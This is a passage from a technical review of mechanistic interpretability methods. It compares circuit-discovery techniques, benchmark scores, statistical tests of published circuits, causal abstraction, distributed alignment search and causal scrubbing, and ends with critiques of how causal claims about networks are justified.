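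Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered most of a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Later studies have used the same comparison. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that a learned-mask method beat ACDC at recovering the published indirect object circuit but did worse on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year. These comparisons assume the hand-made circuits are correct, but the indirect object circuit has the gaps described above.

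ACDC runs the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by applying the gradient estimate from attribution patching to all the edges at once. It then sorts the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k (Syed, Rager and Conmy, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023). EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its score, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unaltered model. Its gradient there is also zero, so every edge would appear irrelevant.

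A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the earlier example with M(a) = a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the gradient rises from 2 to 6, so its average is 4. Multiplying this average by the change in a, which is 2, gives the true effect of 8, whereas the simple estimate gave 4. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, recommends EAP-IG as its default.

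Methods that save computation can find worse circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the methods on one task in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to find a faithful circuit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

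Results like these are hard to compare when each study chooses its own task and score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, in four open models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. With m for the average logit difference and ∅ for the model with every component ablated, the faithfulness score is:

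f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark summarises their scores in two ways, where Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the edges:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the model, so lower is better. If a method's circuits recovered 200% of the model's score at every size, its CPR would be 2, which looks excellent, but its CMD would be 1, the same as for circuits that recover nothing.

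Neither measure can show whether a circuit is the right one. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build transformers with a known circuit. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. Compiled weights look unlike those of a trained model, so for the InterpBench collection, researchers also train a new transformer to keep the known circuit while developing more realistic weights.

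Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for the indirect object task. They measured the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the planted circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5. The table gives some of their results, along with CMD for the indirect object task in two ordinary models.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
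|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, ablating with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, ablating with corrupted inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Averaging gradients over inputs performed best across all the tasks. Exact patching did poorly outside GPT-2, even though it measures what the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they had to run it on fewer prompts, and the effect of removing each edge separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the learned mask method evaluates many edges at once and did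 not perform best either.

EAP with averages had a much worse CMD than EAP-IG over inputs but recovered the planted edges better. This is only one planted circuit, but it shows that a method can be better at reproducing a behaviour and worse at recovering the known mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the related point that finding good candidates is not enough if the score used to choose among them does not rank the better circuit higher.

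Later entries improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team combined several methods' scores and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG over inputs. Another team obtained low CMDs on most tasks, partly by discarding edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of prompts.

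The largest jump came in September 2026, when *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, mixes corrupted activations into all but the top-scoring components, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. This produces a single ranking from which researchers can take circuits of any size.

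Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. It has no upper limit, so very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits, so a random ranking scores about 0.25 because the circuit eventually includes the whole model.

The first flaw had a large effect in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which compared Matryoshka attribution with its own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's 12 pairs of models and tasks. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the model's score. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A circuit that prefers the right answer several times as strongly as the model does may be useful for finding components that promote that answer, but it describes the model poorly. Matryoshka attribution's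 faithfulness also rose earlier as circuits grew, so overshoot did not explain all of its advantage.

JuntaLearner instead corrupts whole sets of components together, starting with large sets and shrinking them, and favours those whose corruption does the most damage. Besides faithfulness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure how much of the behaviour disappears when they corrupt the circuit, and how much remains of that score after subtracting the average damage to other tasks. They averaged both measures over small circuits of attention heads in three models on five tasks, giving the smallest circuits the most weight. With settings tuned for each task, JuntaLearner scored 0.67 on removal and 0.54 after subtracting the damage to other tasks. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 and 0.47, and Matryoshka attribution 0.55 and 0.36. Single-head effects were therefore a better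 guide to good circuits than the earlier arguments might suggest.

The second measure shows a problem that can't be seen from faithfulness alone. For four of the five tasks in one model, removing the circuit that EAP-IG found disabled the intended task about as well as removing any other method's circuit. But for three of the five, removal damaged the other tasks more than the intended one. EAP-IG had ranked many of the same heads highly for different tasks, so it was probably picking out general-purpose components.

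### Statistical tests of published circuits

A benchmark can show that one method beats another, but not whether any particular circuit is good enough. Shi and colleagues treated that question as one of hypothesis testing. They examined six circuits: two compiled by Tracr; the induction circuit and a circuit that predicts variable names in Python function documentation, both from small transformers; and the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small.

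Their three strict tests take an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it.

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that circuit and model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt, with a probability between 40% and 60%. A circuit that trailed the model slightly on every prompt would fail, even if its average score was close.
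- **Independence.** The researchers remove the circuit and run what is left. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit held all the information relevant to the task.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that removing an edge from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those. One unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail.

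| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of a token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The results for the compiled circuits show that it is possible to pass the tests. But a pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because it means only that the data did not contradict the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a circuit with a real flaw would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

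Removing about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, or about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that every component in the indirect object circuit matters, because that test concerned heads rather than edges and allowed the researchers to remove other heads first.

Shi and colleagues used two more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones. For sufficiency, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two discovered circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. For partial necessity, removing the circuit had to do more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits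 came from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when the random circuits could include its own edges. Shi and colleagues concluded that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks", and warned that the results are sensitive to the experimental set-up.

### The case for treating circuits as findings

Defenders of this account can grant all these failures and still argue that a good circuit is a substantial discovery. A transformer need not contain a small part that can do a task by itself. In such a densely connected network, a behaviour might have depended on thousands of small contributions. The researchers could learn only by experiment that 26 of GPT-2's heads recover 87% of the score when the others are held at uninformative averages. Random circuits are weak competition, since a random 90% of the edges will usually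 omit something essential, and a different small circuit might work equally well. Beating random circuits still rules out the possibility that almost any large part of the model would do.

The claim is also specific enough to be proved wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and yield testable predictions. The indirect object circuit specifies particular heads and the routes between them, and anyone with the weights can repeat the experiments. The greedy search and the strict statistical tests did find faults in it, as one would expect of a falsifiable claim. Researchers can repair the circuit, for instance by deleting the unnecessary edges.

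Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model would behave on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

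The researchers based that prediction on what they believed the heads were doing, which the faithfulness score does not measure. The circuit would have had the same scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality if they had identified the name movers and S-inhibition heads only by number. They had other evidence for the names, such as where the heads attend, what they copy, and how they respond to changes in a name or its position.

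## The view that a component is responsible if it plays a role in an algorithm

On another account of causal responsibility, a component is responsible for a behaviour if it carries a variable in an algorithm that the network implements. An explanation must therefore specify which variable each component carries and how the variables combine to produce the output. On this account, descriptions of what the components do, such as "name mover", are the explanation, and finding the components that matter is only preparation for it.

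*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this account in detail. For many tasks, it is easy to write a short program in terms that people understand, but hard to tell whether the program describes how a particular network does the task or is merely a "just-so" story. The test is to make matching interventions on the program and the network. If they respond in matching ways, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

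### An algorithm for comparing two pairs

Their main example is the hierarchical equality task. The input consists of four objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract reasoning, because it requires recognising a relation between relations. One obvious algorithm is:

L = (x₁ = x₂)

R = (x₃ = x₄)

Output = (L = R)

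If the input is three triangles followed by a square, L is true and R is false, so the output is false. The algorithm is also a structural causal model, so researchers can intervene on its variables. Setting L to false on this input makes L and R equal, so the output becomes true. Researchers call the algorithm the high-level model and the network the low-level model.

Other algorithms give the same answers. One might carry the identity of x₁ forward and make every comparison in the last step. Testing the network's answers cannot distinguish between these algorithms, but changing an intermediate variable should have different effects in each.

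Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small hand-built network that does the task. Suppose each object is either 0 or 1. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1. The same goes for x₃ and x₄ with h₃ and h₄. Let d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers compute:

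y = ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

The network's answer is true if y is 0 and false if y is positive. If exactly one pair matches, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is false. If both or neither match, y is 0.

### Alignment maps and constructive abstraction

A researcher needs an alignment map to compare the network with the algorithm. The map assigns a set of network components to each variable in the algorithm, and includes a rule for translating each set's activations into a value of its variable. The sets cannot overlap, but the map can leave some components out. Here, L corresponds to h₁ and h₂, and is true when they are equal. R corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The map leaves out the second hidden layer.

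Write τ for the function that translates a full state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω for the function that translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that has a translation:

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

If we intervene on the network, let it finish running and translate the result, we must get the same state as if we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Many interventions have no translation. For example, no input makes h₁ equal to 500, so the alignment map assigns no value of L to that activation. In practice, researchers rely on activations that the network produces on real inputs.

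This leads to the interchange intervention, which is activation patching on the network and the algorithm in parallel. The researcher chooses a base input, which supplies most of the run, and a source input, which supplies the value to transplant. For example, the base could be (1, 1, 0, 1). Its left pair is equal and its right pair is unequal, so the answer is false. The source could be (1, 0, 0, 0), whose left pair is unequal.

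In the algorithm, transplanting L from the source changes L from true to false. R is already false, so the output becomes true. In the network, the researcher replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source, 1 and 0. Now d and e are both 1, y is 0, and the answer is true, which matches the algorithm's output.

The network outputs false on both original inputs, so the transplant cannot have worked by copying the source's answer. The network gives the new answer only because it combines the left relation from one input with the right relation from the other. In patching studies, researchers usually test whether patching a component moves the output towards the source's answer, which is a less specific prediction.

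### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful trial proves little, so researchers repeat the experiment with many bases and sources. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree in 930 of 1,000 trials, the IIA is 93%. When the base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so IIA is how often the network agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

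Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues tested a larger hand-built network that handles three shapes, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. These give 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for each of L and R, and 531,441 combinations when L and R come from different sources. The network and the algorithm agreed every time, as expected, because the researchers had designed the weights to implement the algorithm.

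A neuron that does nothing can score an IIA of 50% on this task, so that score does not indicate partial success. Suppose half the inputs have an equal left pair, and a researcher aligns L with such a neuron. Patching the neuron never changes the network's answer, so the network matches the algorithm only when the algorithm's answer also stays the same. This happens when the base and source have the same value of L, as they do in half the trials.

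Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a definition of approximate abstraction. They have to choose how to measure the similarity between the translated state of the network and the state of the algorithm, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the results. IIA gives 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ, then takes the average. A more cautious researcher could use the largest error instead. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose, since some inputs may matter so much for safety that an explanation has to be perfect on them. An IIA score is therefore incomplete without the distribution of bases and sources used to compute it.

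### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

The hand-built network has separate neurons for each variable. Trained networks seldom do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network of two hidden neurons that outputs true only if its inputs p and q are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

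h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

Output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network's output is always correct. The natural algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them, so a researcher might align p with h₁ and q with h₂. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Transplanting p should make the output true. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the network outputs false.

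The researcher has the right algorithm but has misaligned its variables with the network. The hidden layer is the input plane turned by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes p and q. If the researcher turns the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly p and q, in that order. Transplanting the first coordinate and turning the result forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs true. The variables are directions in activation space, and neither direction coincides with a neuron. Connectionists such as Smolensky made the same point in 1986.

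### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that in earlier studies researchers had to decide which alignments to test, and could miss structure that was present by testing the wrong ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the alignment instead:

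1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to allot to each variable.
2. Choose a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm outputs when the variable takes its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation vector by a rotation matrix R.
4. Replace the dimensions allotted to the variable in the base's rotated vector with those from the source.
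5. Rotate the combined vector back and let the network finish its run.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output comes closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other inputs.

Only R changes during training. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. If P keeps the dimensions allotted to the variable and sets the rest to 0, the new activation is:

h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

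Here I is the identity matrix, so I − P keeps everything that P removes. A rotation loses no information, and using the base's own activation instead of the source's would leave the run unchanged.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the hierarchical equality task, with random vectors as the objects. The network performed perfectly, even on vectors it had not seen in training. They then used DAS to test three algorithms that each solve the task. For comparison, they searched groups of adjacent neurons for the best alignment and tried the neurons closest to the directions DAS had learned. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer.

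| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

DAS found both equality relations, but a researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the network does not compute them. The high score for the left relation alone is consistent with this, because an algorithm that leaves out R as a separate step describes the same process in less detail. The first object's identity scored no better than a useless neuron would.

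The perfect score came from giving each variable eight dimensions, which used up the whole 16-neuron layer. With two dimensions each, the IIA was still 0.97, so the result did not depend on using the whole layer. In the second layer, the best score for both relations was 0.67, and in the third it was close to chance, presumably because the network had already begun to combine them. Each score is the best of three attempts, measured on the data the researchers used to train the rotation.

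Since DAS searches for a rotation that produces the desired result, it might find one in almost any network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked this on networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. This gives some reassurance about the original finding, which came from small layers, but it also shows that a larger space gives the search more opportunities to succeed by accident. Even in a trained network, a learned subspace may control the output through a route that the network does not normally use.

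A second experiment revealed a different limit. It used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". If the first word is more specific than the second, the second sentence follows from the first, unless a negation reverses the relation. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the relation between the words and another for negation. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00.

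The researchers then searched inside the relation's subspace and found that it split into two parts, one holding the identity of the first word and the other the identity of the second, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Transplanting both words also transplants the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from the two words that determine it. But in the equality network, the same search for the first object's identity inside the left-equality subspace scored only 0.51. The claim that this network represents sameness itself therefore has much stronger support than IIA alone could provide.

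DAS still requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step with Boundless DAS, which learns a mask over the rotated dimensions along with the rotation. The paper applies the method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. The researcher must still propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the activations, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". A low score may therefore mean that the network uses an algorithm nobody has thought to test.

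### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a related test that replaces activations in every way that should make no difference, then measures how much of the behaviour survives. The researcher first writes down which parts of the network matter and what feature of the input each one represents. The method then works backwards from the output, replacing important activations with ones from inputs that have the same value of the feature, and unimportant activations with ones from random inputs.

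Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, and component D outputs true if at least one check succeeds. D also receives input from component C, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters.

Consider the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is true. A scrubbed run could go as follows:

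1. D should depend only on whether at least one check succeeds, so any input with the answer true can take the place of the original. Choose (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, the first check succeeds and the second fails. A can therefore take its activation from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and B from any input whose second number is at most 3, such as (7, 2, 6). C can take its activation from any input at all.
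3. A should depend only on its first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 2.

The run now combines pieces of several unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer true. If A instead checks whether the first number is above 4, replacing 5 with 4 switches it off, and the answer becomes false. Over many runs, such errors raise the network's average loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

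The researchers applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They believed two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks whether a closing parenthesis ever comes too early. The hypothesis scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified both. It was roughly right, but wrong or incomplete in some details.

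For induction heads in a two-layer transformer, the simplest hypothesis scored 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding more routes from the first layer, and treating three heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. Using path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that the standard account of these heads was incomplete.

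Scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the first number is never 4, "above 3" and "above 4" permit the same replacements, so scrubbing does not detect the mistake about A. A vague hypothesis also has an advantage because it permits fewer replacements. If a network is always right, the hypothesis that it somehow computes the right answer from the whole input would pass easily. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the hypotheses are equally specific.

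As with circuits, leaving something out of a hypothesis can improve its score. A hypothesis that ignores GPT-2's negative name movers may seem to explain all of the model's performance, because scrubbing has removed a part that was lowering that performance. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to expose such omissions.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that he still thought its score was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. He added that the work had helped persuade the team to stop interpretability research, because he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model. Another commenter replied that hypotheses about small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well. The two views are compatible, since those networks are far simpler than a language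 model.

### Other methods as special cases

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that causal abstraction covers most of the field's methods, including patching, mediation analysis, circuits, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering (altering activations to push a network's behaviour in a chosen direction). Each method tests whether some high-level causal model is an abstraction of the network, and the methods differ in how much that model contains.

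A test of behaviour alone corresponds to a model with two variables, an input and the output it causes. Mediation analysis adds a third variable between them. If the input can affect the output only through this variable, the input's indirect effect equals its total effect. Path patching uses the result of one interchange intervention as the value for another.

A circuit also corresponds to a model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit. The output is whatever the full network produces when the switch is off, and it should still show the behaviour when the switch is on. This model has no variables for the heads inside the circuit, whereas the algorithm for hierarchical equality has seven variables, including L and R, and implies a separate prediction about the effect of changing each one.

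Sparse autoencoders fit this view less neatly. They expand an activation vector into a longer list of features, most of them 0, and reconstruct the original vector from the list. If the reconstruction were perfect, the features would be another way of writing the activations, and researchers could align them with variables in an algorithm. In practice the reconstruction always has some error, so the result at best approximates the original network.

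Some of this unification is a matter of definition, since one can write a small causal model to describe almost any experiment, but it is still useful for comparing claims. Two studies can both report near-perfect abstraction even though one shows only that a set of heads is enough to produce an answer and the other identifies the intermediate steps.

### What it is to implement a computation

Philosophers face the same question about what makes a physical object a computer. On a simple definition, an object implements a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this makes implementation trivial, because such a match is too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the causal relations that the computation requires.

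Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation describes the system with different variables without losing information, as when DAS rotates a layer. The researcher then groups the new variables and ignores those with no counterpart in the algorithm. The trained equality network counts as implementing the algorithm because rotating its first layer is enough to reveal L and R.

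On this view, part of a network represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get the property wrong. In the algorithm, R meets all three conditions for the property that x₃ and x₄ are the same. It tracks whether they match, the output depends on it, and setting it to false when they do match normally leads to a wrong answer. The corresponding part of the network represents the same property because it plays the same role. A successful probe establishes only the first condition.

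The account depends on which translations are allowed. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores one of these variables non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do. Those networks, which were trained to repeat sequences, encode a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if any translation is allowed, then under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result but deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

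They give an example of how odd a translation can be. Consider a circuit with two intermediate variables:

D₁ = (x₁ = x₂)

D₂ = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

Output = D₂

D₂ already contains the final answer, and nothing uses D₁. A researcher can still recover both variables of the original algorithm by taking L to be D₁ and R to be (D₁ = D₂). These have the right values on any ordinary input. To set L to true, the researcher must fix D₁ at true and also replace the function for D₂ with one that compares only x₃ and x₄. The circuit then gives the same output as the algorithm. By the definition, it implements the algorithm, although patching D₁ alone never changes the output.

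## The view that intervention effects alone do not establish an explanation

The accounts so far differ on which intervention effects matter, but in each, the right effects are enough to establish what is responsible for a behaviour. Some critics think researchers must also state and test the assumptions they use to infer an explanation from an effect. These critics share the aim of finding causes inside networks, but want better support for causal claims. Others doubt that a complete causal explanation is possible, and judge work on a network's internals by what people can do with it.

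### Validation and identification

In *Position*, a call for new reporting standards, Lin and Liu (2026) sum up their argument as "Validation is not identification." Validation measures how well a proposed explanation does on a test, such as the faithfulness score. Identification requires evidence that, together with stated assumptions, rules out every explanation but one. A circuit can score well because it is the mechanism, or because something else in the network produces the same score.

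They list three assumptions behind the claim that a patching study has found the circuit for a behaviour:

- **Circuit completeness.** The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity.** Patching does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency.** The score reflects the property the researcher wants to explain.

Suppose that patching one head on the capital prompt raises the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" by 5. That measurement could be the same in each of the following cases. If a second head also carries the country to the end of the prompt, the first assumption is false. If the patch works by switching on a later head that does nothing on ordinary prompts, the second is false. If the patch lowers the logit of "Berlin" and leaves that of "Paris" unchanged, the third is false for a researcher who wants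 to know how the model recalls Paris.

Other methods need other assumptions. A researcher who uses distributed alignment search assumes that the search has found a real correspondence between network and algorithm rather than an artefact of the optimisation. A researcher who explains behaviour with sparse autoencoder features assumes that those features are the network's own units rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Leask and colleagues tested this second assumption. About a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so which features a researcher finds depends partly on the chosen size of the autoencoder.

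Lin and Liu model their proposal on econometrics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to state the assumptions that make the inference valid, for instance that the people who joined did not differ in relevant ways from those who stayed out. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but readers can see which ones the inference depends on. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, researchers should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. The proposal does not commit anyone to a particular theory of causation, and it exempts papers that make only descriptive claims.

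### Two audits of published papers

Lin and Liu argue that this gap is common. They examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, though three included a weaker sensitivity analysis. Five papers offered a validation score as causal support without separating validation from identification, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were written to expose flaws in existing methods. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts show that the problem occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

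Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for an argument about identification, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made authors in that area more careful.

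The coders in this second audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They could not tell from these whether the main text had a section on assumptions, so the count of zero out of 30 adds little to the first audit, although Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust finding. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers do not state their assumptions clearly, but vague coding rules or the missing main texts could also explain the disagreement.

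Lin and Liu are also somewhat harsh on the indirect object circuit. They fault Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumptions that the circuit covers every pathway and that patching activates no parallel ones. But Wang and colleagues tested for missing and backup heads, and reported where their circuit fell short. A numbered list of assumptions would have made these problems easier to find, but that is a smaller benefit than Lin and Liu suggest.

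### Pearl's ladder

A claim can also go wrong because its evidence bears on a different kind of question. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper on causality and generalisation, sorts questions by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual). Its main example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

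| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
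| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the ladder of causation does not justify a claim on a higher one. A probe on some layer may predict refusal accurately only because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. Changing the probed activations would help show whether they influence refusal directly.

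Even evidence from the right rung may fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but a magnet separates them. The variations available to a researcher likewise limit what they can identify in a network. If every prompt that changes the sentiment of a text also changes its topic, no analysis of those prompts can separate the network's representation of sentiment from that of topic.

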